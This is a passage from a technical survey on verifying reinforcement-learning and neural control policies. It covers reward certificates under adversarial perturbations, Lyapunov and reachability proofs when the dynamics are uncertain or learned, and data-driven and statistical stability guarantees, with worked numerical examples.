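*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the expected reward by solving an optimization problem over all distributions of runs that are close enough to the distribution without an attack. This method allows other measures of attack size. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) also bounds the expected reward, but aims to train policies that are guaranteed to withstand larger attacks.

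A guaranteed average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore bound a different quantity,

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the total reward, E the average over runs and β a negative number. This penalizes low rewards heavily. A policy that earns 1 in 90% of runs and 0 in the others has an average of 0.9, but at β = −5 it scores only 0.45. A policy that always earns 0.8 scores 0.8 and is therefore preferable. In their experiments, training with some aversion to risk generally raised the guaranteed values, while too much made the policies overcautious and lowered them.

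Li, Panda and Xiang assume in their calculation that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues proved that this is the worst case for their own bound, but Li, Panda and Xiang assume it for a wider range of attacks.

| Certificate | Limit on the attack | What it guarantees | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Total over the run | Average reward or probability of success | 95%, from 10,000 episodes |
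| Wu and colleagues, smoothing whole runs | Each step | Average or percentile of the reward | Statistical, from sampled runs |
| Wu and colleagues, search | Each step | Lowest reward from one starting state | Statistical, from sampled noise |
| *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* | Total over the run | Average reward | Statistical, from sampled runs |
| *CAMP in the Odyssey* | Total over the run | Average reward | Statistical, from sampled runs |
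| Li, Panda and Xiang | Total, all at the first step | Risk-averse score | 99%, from sampled runs |

All of these methods need to run the environment but don't need its equations. The stated confidence covers only sampling error, not differences between the simulator and the real system or starting states that the sampled runs never included. A solver that has the equations, like Z3 in the toy Pong proof, has to account for every starting state.

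## What can be proved when the model is uncertain or learned?

A proof doesn't need the exact dynamics if it holds for every model in a set that contains the real dynamics. The claim that the set contains them has to come from physics, measurements or an assumption, because a verifier can only check the property for the set it is given.

### Proving a property for every model in a set

Take an environment of the form

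x′ = ax + u + w,

where engineers don't know the number a or the disturbance w exactly, and use the policy u = −0.5x from the earlier sections. The closed loop is x′ = (a − 0.5)x + w.

Suppose first that w is 0 and that a lies between 1.1 and 1.4. The factor a − 0.5 then lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so the state shrinks by at least 10% per step and every run converges to 0. The Lyapunov function V = x² falls by at least 19% per step. Because the same V works for the whole range, the proof also covers environments in which a changes from step to step. With several state variables, a system that switches between two stable environments can be unstable, so checking each environment separately is not enough.

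If a may be as large as 1.6, the factor can reach 1.1 and the proof fails. The policy may still work. If a is 1.2 in the real environment, every run converges, but a verifier given only the range has to allow for 1.6.

Now suppose that a is exactly 1.2 and that w can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step. Then

|x′| ≤ 0.7|x| + 0.1, which is the same as |x′| − 1/3 ≤ 0.7(|x| − 1/3).

When |x| exceeds 1/3, the excess shrinks by at least 30% per step, so every run converges to the band |x| ≤ 1/3, and a run inside the band stays there. No proof can guarantee a narrower band, because the state settles at 1/3 if w is 0.1 at every step. With both kinds of uncertainty (a up to 1.4 and |w| up to 0.1), the band widens to |x| ≤ 1.

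### Limits that engineers state in advance

The simplest source for the set is a limit that engineers can justify from physics or measurements. An earlier section used the environment x′ = g(x) + u, where g(x) is unknown but always lies between x and 1.4x. One can write this limit as a quadratic constraint,

(g − x)(g − 1.4x) ≤ 0,

because the product is negative or zero exactly when g lies between the two values. The next state under the policy is g − 0.5x, and expanding the brackets confirms that

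(g − 0.5x)² − 0.81x² = 4.5(g − x)(g − 1.4x) − 3.5(g − 1.4x)².

Neither term on the right can be positive, so V = x² falls by at least 19% per step for every permitted g. A solver finds the multiplier 4.5 by convex optimization, as in the sum-of-squares proofs. The same approach works with many variables and constraints, and the constraints can also describe the neurons of a policy.

A small-gain condition uses less information, only a limit on the size of the error. Let the environment be x′ = 1.2x + u + δ + w, where δ is everything that the linear model leaves out, and suppose that |δ| never exceeds γ times the largest |x| so far. With the policy in place, x′ = 0.7x + δ + w. A push of size 1 at every step can move the state by at most

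1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … = 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.33.

The error can feed back at most γ times this amount. If 3.33γ is below 1, the effect shrinks each time round the loop, so the state stays bounded. The condition holds for every γ below 0.3, which covers every a between 0.9 and 1.5.

The policy in fact stabilizes the system for every a between −0.5 and 1.5. The small-gain condition misses most of this range because it depends only on how large the error can be, not on whether the error pushes the state towards the goal or away from it. But it also covers errors that are nonlinear or depend on earlier states.

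*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) applies this idea to neural policies, using a linear model and an "uncertainty block" that produces δ. The traditional version also needs a gain for the policy, which is a limit on the size of the action relative to the size of the input. A policy that can only push left or right has no finite gain, because it applies its full force even when the input is close to 0. For other neural policies, the gain is usually a very loose description of how the policy behaves.

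They therefore look for fixed limits on the policy's input, its action, and the input and output of the uncertainty block. A neural network verifier proves that the action stays within its limit as long as the input does. They must then use the linear model to show that the input stays within its limit as long as the action, the disturbance and δ do. If every limit follows from the others in this way, none can be the first to break, so the system always stays within all four. On a cart-pole task, Wang and colleagues report a result five times better than the gain-based method's.

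Their proof allows a disturbance of limited size at every step, indefinitely. They contrast this with methods based on integral quadratic constraints, which limit the disturbance's total energy, so it must eventually die out. Both guarantees depend on the disturbance staying within the stated limits. Wang and colleagues write that the linear model can come from data, provided the uncertainty block covers all of the model's errors.

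### Gaussian processes and smoothness

Engineers with little information will choose a generous limit, which data can narrow. A common tool for this is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction μ of the next state for each state and action, with an uncertainty σ that is small near measured points and grows with distance from them.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use such a model to prove stability. They write the dynamics as f = h + g, where h is a known model from physics and g is its unknown error. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

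‖f(x, u) − μ(x, u)‖ ≤ βσ(x, u) for all states x and actions u,

where β is a known number. (Here δ is a probability, not the model error of the previous example.) The inequality defines the set of possible dynamics.

The proof checks Lyapunov's decrease condition on a grid of states. At each grid point x, with u = π(x), the condition is

V(μ(x, u)) + L_V βσ(x, u) < V(x) − Lτ.

The Lipschitz constants L_V, L_f and L_π limit how sharply V, the dynamics and the policy can change, respectively. The limit on V lets the second term on the left cover the model's error. The term Lτ covers the states between grid points. Here τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L = L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V.

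With f = 1.2x + u, u = −0.5x and V = x² for states between −1 and 1, the constants are L_V = 2, L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.5, so L = 5.6. Suppose τ is 0.001 and the prediction μ is exact. At x = 0.5, V falls from 0.25 to 0.1225, and the proof succeeds if the error bound βσ is below about 0.06. At x = 0.2, the bound must be below about 0.007, so the model must be much more accurate near the goal. For states closer to 0 than about 0.1, even a perfect model fails the condition on this grid. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that learning starts from a policy that already stabilizes a small region around the goal.

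The algorithm then enlarges the certified region. It takes measurements only at states and actions where it can show that the system will stay inside the region, updates the model, and chooses the policy with the largest certified level set. In an illustrative example, the region reached its full size after 30 measurements. In a simulation, the algorithm improved a neural policy for an inverted pendulum without the pendulum falling over.

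The probability 1 − δ applies to the model as a whole. Every run from the certified region converges if the error bound holds, but the proof guarantees nothing about any run if it doesn't.

The error bound needs an assumption about smoothness. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) uses a version for noise-free data, in which the error at x is at most Bσ(x). B limits the norm of the unknown function, and so how sharply it can vary. Jackson and colleagues made the same kind of assumption. A function with a narrow spike between two measurements fits the data as well as a smooth one, but its norm is much larger. The limit B excludes the function with the spike, but the measurements can't establish whether the unknown function has one.

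### A neural model with an error bound

A neural network can also learn the dynamics, but it gives no uncertainty σ with its predictions. In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, Quartz and colleagues instead bound the network's error with Lipschitz constants. They train one network, φ, to predict the rate of change f(x, u), then train a policy together with a Lyapunov function V. The solver dReal checks the result.

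Suppose that every pair of state and action lies within a distance δ of a sampled pair, and that the network's error at the samples is at most α. Between a sample and an unsampled pair, f can change by at most K_f δ and the network by at most K_φ δ, where K_f and K_φ are their Lipschitz constants. The network's error is therefore at most

K_f δ + α + K_φ δ everywhere.

If the slope of V is at most M, this error can change the rate at which V falls by at most M times the error. The solver therefore has to prove that V falls faster than a margin β > M(K_f δ + α + K_φ δ) under the learned dynamics, which ensures that V also falls under the real dynamics. The table shows the values for two of the three test systems. The second-to-last row follows from the rows above it.

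| Quantity | Van der Pol oscillator | Unicycle following a path |
|---|---|---|
| K_f, for the real dynamics | 3.46 | at most 45 |
| K_φ, for the network | 5.20 | 108 |
| δ, distance to the nearest sample | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| α, largest error at a sample | 0.0085 | 0.007 |
| M, steepest slope of V | 1.249 | 4.43 |
| M(K_f δ + α + K_φ δ) | 0.016 | 0.099 |
| β, required margin | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The oscillator has two state variables and no policy, and its model used 9 million samples from a square with sides of length 3. On a regular grid, that many points are 0.001 apart, so every state is within 0.0005 of a sample in each coordinate. Random sampling would leave some states about 0.002 from the nearest sample, and the error term would then exceed β. With four variables, the same spacing would require 81 trillion points. Zhou and colleagues tested only low-dimensional systems and leave higher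 dimensions to future work.

The method also assumes that K_f is known. For the unicycle, Zhou and colleagues calculated it from the derivatives of the true dynamics, although the method is meant to work without them. Samples alone give only a lower limit on K_f, as the example with f₁ and f₂ showed, so in practice an engineer would need a physical argument for its value.

The guarantee also assumes that the linear approximation of the dynamics at the goal is known. A proof using that approximation covers a small ball around the goal, with radius 0.2 for the oscillator, where the solver can't verify the decrease condition. Under these assumptions, the certified regions were larger than those of a standard linear controller. For the oscillator, the region was comparable to the one the same method found with the true equations.

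### Conformal prediction and reachable sets

Conformal prediction replaces assumptions about smoothness with an assumption about where the data come from. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) combine it with reachable sets. They train a neural network to predict the next state, then run the policy another 1,000 times to measure how far the real states are from the predicted ones.

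The 901st smallest of the 1,000 recorded errors bounds the error at a single step with 90% probability. If the next run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001, so it exceeds this value at most 10% of the time. The exact condition is exchangeability, meaning that reordering the runs would not change their joint probabilities. The bound holds for any type of network, even if the dynamics are random or discontinuous.

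A safety proof needs a bound that holds at all steps of a run simultaneously. The simple method is to divide the permitted 10% equally among the steps. With 50 steps, each gets 0.2%, and the bound for each step is the 999th smallest error at that step. With more than 100 steps, 1,000 runs are too few to give a finite bound. The other method is to multiply each error in a run by a weight and record only the largest result, choosing weights that keep the resulting sets small. In most of the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the two methods gave almost the same result.

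The reachable set at step t consists of all states within the error bound of the predicted state. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the starting state passes. They test N = 2,000 new starting states. If a share p of them passes, their theorem gives a probability of a safe run of at least

(p − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) (1 − α)(1 − δ),

where α = 0.1 is the permitted error of the conformal bounds and δ = 0.05 that of the estimate of p. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, this gives only about 83%.

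The seven test settings are simulations:

- a cart-pole;
- a car that has to stay in its lane;
- a quadrotor in two dimensions;
- a quadrotor in three dimensions;
- a two-dimensional quadrotor that has to keep its distance from moving obstacles;
- CarGoal, in which a car with 72 sensor values drives to a goal among hazards;
- half-cheetah, a running robot with a speed limit.

Ma and colleagues also train the policy and the model so that the reachable sets stay small and safe, and compare the result with five existing methods for safe reinforcement learning. On the cart-pole, none of the five gives a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (1 second), while the new method gives a high probability of safety for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds). On the quadrotors, two of the existing methods produced policies that were verifiably safe for about as long as the new method's, but only because the drone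 had learned to barely move.

The theorem requires 90% coverage for every individual starting state, but conformal prediction normally guarantees coverage only on average over starting states, so it could be perfect for easy starts and poor for a few difficult ones. (As printed, the condition also requires the reachable set to avoid the unsafe region with probability 1 − α, whereas the proof needs the real run to stay inside the reachable set.) Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α would remove most of the problem and weaken the guarantee only slightly, because a run can be unsafe only if its starting state did not pass or its error exceeded the bound.

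The guarantee assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones, so it holds only under the same conditions. If the policy is retrained, the pole's mass changes or the system starts from different states, the recorded errors no longer apply and new runs are needed. The method also assumes that the policy observes the full state.

### Verifying in fewer dimensions

Many policies act on camera images or laser readings, which have too many dimensions for a grid. Reed and colleagues use an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses a state into a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the state from them. They verify the system in this compressed "latent" space and then translate the result back to the original space.

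Compression can destroy information that determines the next state. They give the example of a system with

x′ = x + y and y′ = 0.1x − y,

compressed to the single number z = x + y. The next value of z is 1.1x, which z alone doesn't determine. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have z = 1, but z becomes 1.1 from the first and 0 from the second. The latent dynamics therefore give a set of possible next values for each z, and a proof has to cover them all.

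The method has four steps:

1. Train an encoder from sampled states and their successors. The encoder has to be a convex function, which makes it easier to determine where a region of the original space ends up.
2. Divide the latent space into cells. Enlarge the unsafe regions and shrink the goal, so that mistakes in the mapping can't make an unsafe state look safe.
3. Use a Gaussian process with an error bound to find every cell that the system could enter from each cell.
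4. Search for cells from which every possible path reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell.

The largest test is a robot that navigates around obstacles. Its 24 laser distance readings and its position in the plane make up 26 dimensions, which the encoder reduces to 2. The method verified about 48% of the latent space, and building the table of transitions between cells took about 1.7 hours on average. The robot is very simple, because it moves in a plane and follows velocity commands exactly. With fixed obstacles, its position determines all 24 readings, so a two-dimensional description is plausible from the start. A robot with 26 independent joints and speeds would be a much harder test.

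A smaller experiment compares a learned model with known equations for the same system, which has three state variables and spirals in towards the origin. A verifier proved from the equations that every state reaches a region around the origin, but it couldn't prove this with a learned model in the same three dimensions. One variable changes so slowly that the error bound allowed the state to stay in the same cell for ever. Compressing the system to two dimensions solved this problem because the encoder mixed the slow variable with faster ones. The method then verified nearly all of the latent space.

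Reed and colleagues' stated confidence of at least 99.99% covers only the mapping of regions into the latent space. The smoothness assumption is still needed for the dynamics. The robot's laser readings violate it, because they jump when a beam moves past the corner of an obstacle and hits whatever lies behind. Reed and colleagues respond that the Gaussian process models a continuous function in the latent space that contains the jumps, which makes the result more cautious and leaves some regions unverified. They also assume that a function with a finite norm matches the true one to within 10⁻¹⁰. Such a function may exist, but its norm B could be very large, and the error bound grows in proportion to B.

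### Environments described by constraints

For some systems, writing an equation for the environment is unrealistic. For example, a program that controls how fast a computer sends data can't predict what other users of the network will do. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) describes such environments by constraining which transitions are permitted. Its tool, whiRL, takes a rule T(x, x′) that is true whenever the system could move from state x to state x′ in one step.

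One test system is Aurora, a neural network that sets the sending rate of an internet connection. Its input contains the last ten values of three statistics about delay and packet loss. The rule T requires the next input to contain the same history shifted by one place, with a new entry at the end that reflects the chosen rate. The network conditions in that entry are otherwise unrestricted.

The tool joins k copies of the policy into one larger neural network, links their inputs with T, and uses a neural network verifier to search for a run of k steps that violates the requirement. The tool was also used to test Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video, and DeepRM, which assigns jobs to computers.

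| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Don't keep the same rate for ever when the connection is excellent | No violation found for k up to 10 |
| Aurora | Eventually raise the rate when the connection is excellent | Violated |
| Aurora | Lower the rate when packet loss is high | Violated |
| Aurora | Eventually lower the rate when packet loss stays high | No violation for k up to 8 |
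| Pensieve | Don't stream a whole short video at the lowest resolution when downloads are fast | Violated |
| Pensieve | Don't keep choosing a higher resolution when downloads are slow | No violation for k up to 8 |
| DeepRM | Four rules about when to start a job and when to wait | One proved, three violated |

In the first Aurora violation, the policy kept lowering its rate on an excellent connection until it reached the minimum, and stayed there. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that Pensieve tends to choose low resolutions because its reward penalizes interruptions heavily. They caution that they had to modify all three systems, so the violations may not occur in the published versions. For example, they retrained Aurora with ReLU neurons because the verifier couldn't handle the original ones.

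Finding no violation for k up to 8 proves the requirement only for runs up to that length, or for repeating cycles that fit within it. Longer runs soon take too long to check. For the last Aurora requirement, k = 3 took seconds and k = 8 took hours, while k = 9 had not finished after a day. The DeepRM rules each concern a single decision, so a proof of one holds regardless of run length and needs no model of the environment.

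If T permits every transition that can really happen, a proof is sound. But T may also permit transitions that can't happen, and a counterexample that uses one is spurious. The rule for Aurora doesn't limit how packet loss responds to the sending rate, so a violation could depend on a response that no real network would give. The violation under high packet loss can't be spurious in this way, because it is a single decision with no transition. It may still depend on a history of measurements that never occurs, since the search allowed every possible input as a starting state.

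An engineer who suspects that a counterexample is spurious can replay it in a simulator, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu, or add the missing constraint to T and search again. Each added constraint makes spurious counterexamples rarer, but if it excludes something that can really happen, the proofs are no longer sound.

### How wide the set should be

A wider set is more likely to contain the real environment, but fewer properties hold for all its members. In the example x′ = ax + u + w, let a lie within r of 1.2 and |w| be at most 0.1. The smallest band to which all runs provably converge is |x| ≤ 0.1 / (0.3 − r):

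| Range of a | Guaranteed band |
|---|---|
| exactly 1.2 | \|x\| ≤ 0.33 |
| 1.1 to 1.3 | \|x\| ≤ 0.5 |
| 1.0 to 1.4 | \|x\| ≤ 1 |
| 0.95 to 1.45 | \|x\| ≤ 2 |
| 0.91 to 1.49 | \|x\| ≤ 10 |
| 0.9 to 1.5 | none |

As the range widens, the guarantee weakens slowly at first and then collapses. If the true value is 1.2, raising the top of the range from 1.4 to 1.49 doesn't change the real system, but it makes the provable band ten times as wide.

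Conformal prediction involves the same choice. If Ma and colleagues lowered α from 10% to 1%, the highest probability their theorem can certify would rise from 83% to 91%. But every reachable set would have to grow to cover rarer errors, so fewer starting states would pass.

Changing the policy can sometimes extend the proof to a wider range of a. With u = −0.8x, the closed-loop factor for a between 1.1 and 1.6 lies between 0.3 and 0.8, so the proof that failed for u = −0.5x succeeds. However, a sensor error now changes the action by 60% more. No policy of the form u = −kx works if the range of a is 2 or more wide, because a − k must stay strictly between −1 and 1 for every possible a.

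Measurements can show that an assumed range is too narrow, but not that it is wide enough. For example, if x = 1, u = −0.5 and the next state is 1.05, then a + w must be 1.55, which is impossible if a is between 1.0 and 1.4 and |w| ≤ 0.1.

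## Can safety or stability be certified from data without building a model?

A proof can work directly from recorded data, without a fitted model, but it needs an assumption that connects the recorded states to all the others. Samari and colleagues call such methods direct. Indirect methods first learn a model and then bound its error, like most of those in the previous section. Their survey sorts the guarantees into three kinds:

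| Guarantee | Data needed | Assumption | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Often a single recorded run | The system belongs to a known class, such as linear systems | The property holds without exceptions |
| Lipschitz-based | A recording near every state | A limit on how sharply the dynamics can change | The property holds without exceptions in the region covered |
| Statistical | Independent random samples | Later use resembles the sampling | Violations are rare, with a stated confidence |

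The first two rows apply to deterministic systems. If the system itself is random, even a perfect analysis can only give the probability that a run is safe.

### When data prove that a linear policy is stable

Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, call data informative for a property if every system that could have produced the data has that property. The real system is one of them, and the data can't show which. They apply this to linear systems,

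x′ = Ax + Bu,

where the matrices A and B are unknown and the recordings contain no noise. With a linear policy u = Kx, the closed loop is x′ = (A + BK)x. It is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of A + BK has size below 1.

Take the environment f₁ from the earlier sections, x′ = 1.2x + u, with the policy u = −0.5x. Suppose the engineers know only that the environment has the form x′ = ax + bu. They run the policy for one step from x = 1 and observe the next state, 0.7. Every consistent environment then satisfies

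a − 0.5b = 0.7.

The recording is consistent with a = 1.2 and b = 1, but also with a = 0.7 and b = 0, or a = 5.7 and b = 10. In each case the closed loop is x′ = 0.7x, so one recording proves that the policy is stable. If the engineers had applied no action at x = 1, they would have observed x′ = 1.2. That would determine a but not b, so the closed-loop factor 1.2 − 0.5b could be anything. The policy would be stable if b = 1 but unstable if b = 0.

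The first recording succeeded because it fixed the closed loop, and noise-free data always have to do this. To see why, suppose that A and B fit the data, and that A₀ and B₀ describe a change that makes no difference to any recorded step, so that A₀x + B₀u = 0 for every recorded state and action. Then A + αA₀ and B + αB₀ also fit the data for every number α, and their closed loop is

A + BK + α(A₀ + B₀K).

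With one state variable, the closed-loop matrix is a single number. It stays between −1 and 1 for every α only if a₀ + b₀k = 0, which makes the closed loop the same for all consistent systems.

With several variables the argument needs another step, because adding a nonzero matrix can leave all the eigenvalues unchanged. For large α, the term αF₀, where F₀ = A₀ + B₀K, dominates, so the eigenvalues of A + BK + αF₀ can only stay below 1 in size if all the eigenvalues of F₀ are 0. Multiplying an undetectable change on the left by any matrix gives another undetectable change, so the eigenvalues of F₀ᵀF₀ must also all be 0. Since F₀ᵀF₀ is symmetric, it must be the zero matrix. Hence F₀ = 0, and A + BK is the same for every consistent system. Van Waarde and colleagues prove the same result as a lemma.

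The data must determine the closed loop completely, but they need not determine A and B separately. They therefore contain a model of the environment under one policy only. The result extends to unrecorded states because the environment is assumed to be linear. The nonlinear environment f₂ would have produced the same recording, but some of its runs do not converge.

### Designing a policy from the same data

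Engineers who can still choose the policy may need less data than it takes to identify the system. Van Waarde and colleagues give an example with two state variables,

x₁′ = 1.5x₁ + u, x₂′ = x₁ + 0.5x₂,

which is unstable without control. They record two steps, both with the action −1, in which the state moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then to (−0.25, 1). Each equation has three unknown coefficients, so two steps can't identify the system. But the policy u = −x₁ − 0.5x₂ would have chosen −1 in both states, so the data show what happens under this policy. The eigenvalues of the closed loop have size 0.87, which proves that it is stable.

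This is the only linear policy that these two steps can prove stable. The policy u = −1.2x₁ − 0.5x₂ also stabilizes the real system. However, the data fit another system equally well, with

x₁′ = 10.5x₁ + 4.5x₂ + 10u

and the same second equation, and there this policy is unstable. An engineer who was handed this policy to verify would need a third recording, while a designer could simply pick the other one.

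Sometimes the data are not enough to certify any policy. If the only recording starts at x = 0 with u = 1 and ends at x = 1, then b = 1 and a is unknown. Each possible environment can be stabilized by some linear policy, but no single one stabilizes both a = 1 and a = −1. Finding the policy with the lowest quadratic cost is harder than finding a stabilizing one, and van Waarde and colleagues show that it takes essentially as much data as identifying the environment.

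Prior knowledge can relax these conditions. *Data-Driven Stabilization Using Prior Knowledge on Stabilizability and Controllability* (Shakouri, van Waarde and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the second of two state variables is 0 throughout the recorded data. The data don't show how that variable behaves when it isn't 0, so engineers can't prove from the data alone that any policy stabilizes the system. Suppose they also know that the system is stabilizable, meaning that some linear policy stabilizes it. The second variable must then shrink by itself, because the action doesn't affect it. The policy u = −x₁ therefore stabilizes every system consistent with both the data and this prior knowledge, although the closed loop is still partly unknown.

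A system is controllable if suitable actions can steer it from any state to any other. Shakouri and colleagues prove that knowing a system is controllable never reduces the data needed to stabilize it. This knowledge rules out only isolated exceptions among the systems consistent with the data, and any policy that stabilizes all the remaining systems also stabilizes those exceptions.

When recordings are noisy, many systems remain possible even after a long experiment, and the proof has to cover them all. Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023), in *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, describe this as robust control in which the data define the set of possible systems. They acknowledge that the set can also be described as a model with uncertainty around it, and they suspect that whether the data contain enough information matters more than whether the method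 is direct or indirect.

When measurements contain errors, larger recorded motions give tighter bounds on the closed-loop factor. In the one-variable example, suppose the measured next state may be wrong by up to 0.05. A step from x = 1 to 0.7 gives a factor between 0.65 and 0.75, which still proves stability. A step from x = 0.1 to 0.07 gives a factor between 0.2 and 1.2, which doesn't prove stability because the factor could exceed 1.

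### Neural policies on unknown linear systems

A neural policy doesn't apply a fixed K, so a few steps under the policy don't reveal its closed loop at other states. The extensions to neural policies therefore need more data, with as many independent recordings as state variables and actions combined, which is enough to identify A and B.

In *Model-Free Verification for Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) verify a known neural policy on an unknown linear system from noise-free data. They replace each neuron with a quadratic constraint, like the one for the unknown function g in the previous section, and use convex optimization to search for a Lyapunov function. They substitute an expression built from the data wherever the system matrices A and B would normally appear. The paper also gives the formula for recovering A and B from the same data, so "model-free"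 means only that the method skips this step.

The first test is of a policy that keeps a car in its lane, with four state variables and one action. The method proves stability when it has five or more recordings, and the result is almost the same as with the true equations. It finds no proof with fewer recordings.

Safety was harder to prove. The car starts within 0.1 of the lane's centre and has to stay within 2 of it. The method computes a reachable set for each step, as in the proofs with known dynamics, but the set leaves the permitted range at the third step, so the proof covers only two steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating over the steps. They also describe a check that avoids this accumulation by testing over a single step whether a region is invariant, meaning that no run can leave it.

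The second test is a nonlinear pendulum. Wang and colleagues use five recordings very close to the goal state, where a linear system is a good approximation, and conclude that the policy is stable there. The theorem doesn't bound the approximation error, so it gives no region of attraction for the nonlinear pendulum. The test is also easier than it looks because, in the equations as printed, the goal angle of 3.14 is the hanging position, where friction would bring the pendulum to rest without any policy.

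*Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Coulson and Xu) allows for noise if its total energy over the recording has a known limit. A single Lyapunov function must then work for every linear system that fits the data within this limit. In the paper's example, a policy with two layers of 32 neurons balances a linearized pendulum, and three recorded steps (0.06 seconds of motion) are enough to certify a region of attraction. With noise, the certified region is 20% smaller, and the permitted noise is tiny, with no single error larger than about 0.0007.

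Recordings of the policy at work may not be suitable for such a proof. Near the goal, the actions of a smooth neural policy are almost a linear function of the states, so they add hardly any independent information. Zhang and colleagues note that closed-loop data may fail their condition, and leave this problem to future work. Engineers can avoid it by running an experiment with actions the policy would not choose, if the system tolerates them.

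*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) designs a neural policy and a neural Lyapunov function together. It points out that checking such a function over the whole state space is undecidable if the dynamics contain sines or the networks use tanh.

Other kinds of structure can replace linearity. In a monotone system, two runs that start in a certain order stay in that order. The closed loop under f₂ has this property. If engineers know this, they can record one run from 3.9 and one from −3.9 and conclude that every run starting between them stays between them. Once both recorded runs are within 0.01 of the goal, so are all the runs between them. Samari and colleagues list transport networks and chemical reactions among monotone systems, and note that monotonicity can remove the need for a limit on slopes.

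### What a limit on the slope can prove

Engineers who don't know what class the system belongs to may still be able to bound how sharply its dynamics change. In the earlier example, with policy u = −0.5x and environment x′ = g(x) + u, they might know that g(x) = 1.2x exactly for |x| ≤ 1, and that beyond this range the slope of g never exceeds 1.3 in absolute value.

For x above 1, g(x) can differ from g(1) = 1.2 by at most 1.3(x − 1). It therefore lies between 2.5 − 1.3x and 1.3x − 0.1. After the policy subtracts 0.5x, the next state satisfies

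2.5 − 1.8x ≤ x′ ≤ 0.8x − 0.1.

The upper limit is always below x. The lower limit is above −x exactly when 0.8x < 2.5, or x < 3.125. The same holds by symmetry for negative states, so |x| shrinks at every step from any start with |x| < 3.125. For any such start, the largest possible ratio of |x′| to |x| along the run is below 1, so the run converges to 0.

No proof from the same assumptions can extend this region, because the assumptions allow a g that falls with slope −1.3 beyond x = 1 and satisfies g(−x) = −g(x). With that g, a run starting at 3.125 alternates between 3.125 and −3.125 forever.

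The certified region depends strongly on the limit:

| Assumed limit on the slope | Certified starts |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | \|x\| < 3.43 |
| 1.3 | \|x\| < 3.13 |
| 1.4 | \|x\| < 2.89 |
| 1.6 | \|x\| < 2.55 |
| 2 | \|x\| < 1.6 |
| 3 | \|x\| < 1.2 |

A limit that is too low invalidates the proof. Suppose the engineers assume a limit of 1.3, but g has slope −1.6 beyond x = 1. From x = 3, which they have certified, the state jumps to −3.5, then to 4.55, and moves further from 0 at every step.

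More recordings enlarge the region. As in the grid-based proof by Berkenkamp and colleagues, a margin covers the states between them. In the general rule that Samari and colleagues give, the condition to be proved is h(x) ≤ 0, and μ is the largest value of h at the recorded states. If every state lies within a distance ϱ of a recorded one and the slope of h is at most L, the condition holds everywhere as long as

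μ + Lϱ ≤ 0.

In the example, h is the change in |x| over one step, |x′| − |x|. Its slope is at most 1.3 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.8. Suppose the engineers record one step from each of the states ±1.1, ±1.3, …, ±4.9, and all 40 steps agree with f₁. The smallest drop in |x| is 0.33, at |x| = 1.1, and every state with |x| between 1 and 5 is within 0.1 of a recorded one. Throughout this range, h is therefore at most −0.33 + 2.8 × 0.1 = −0.05, so |x| shrinks and the certified region extends to 5 instead of 3.125.

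As with the neural model in the previous section, the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each variable ranges from −5 to 5, a square grid that puts every state within 0.1 of a recorded one needs 50 recordings for one variable, about 5,000 for two, 100 million for four and nearly 10²⁷ for twelve. Random samples can replace the grid, but the proof then holds only with a stated confidence, and Samari and colleagues note that the number needed still grows exponentially.

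The method also requires engineers to start the system in each of these states. Samari and colleagues therefore consider it suited mainly to simulators. On a real vehicle, some of these states would occur just before a crash.

### Counting runs without a failure

Statistical guarantees don't require assuming a class of systems or a limit on slopes. If a policy fails in a share p of all runs, the probability that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 1% and N = 300, this is 4.9%. After 300 runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million with the same confidence takes about 3 million runs without a failure.

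A statistical bound on the failure rate does not rule out failures. In Bak and Tran's simulations of ACAS Xu, each collision-free batch of 1.5 million encounters shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2 in a million such encounters end in a collision, but the system was still unsafe.

The bound also applies only to the distribution of starts in the test. Suppose a policy always fails from one region and never fails elsewhere. If that region contains 0.9% of the test starts but 20% of the starts in real use, the policy's failure rate is below 1% in the test, as the bound says, and 20% in real use. The runs must also be independent, so 300 consecutive steps of one run don't count as 300 samples. If one of the 300 runs fails and the engineers repair the policy, it must be tested on new starts, because the repair was chosen to suit the old ones.

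### Certificates fitted to random samples

The same reasoning can apply to a Lyapunov function or barrier certificate fitted to data. In the scenario approach, engineers choose a form for the certificate, such as a polynomial with v adjustable coefficients. They then draw N random states, observe the next state from each, and choose coefficients that satisfy the certificate's conditions at all the samples. The conditions may still fail at other states, so the engineers also need to know how often that happens.

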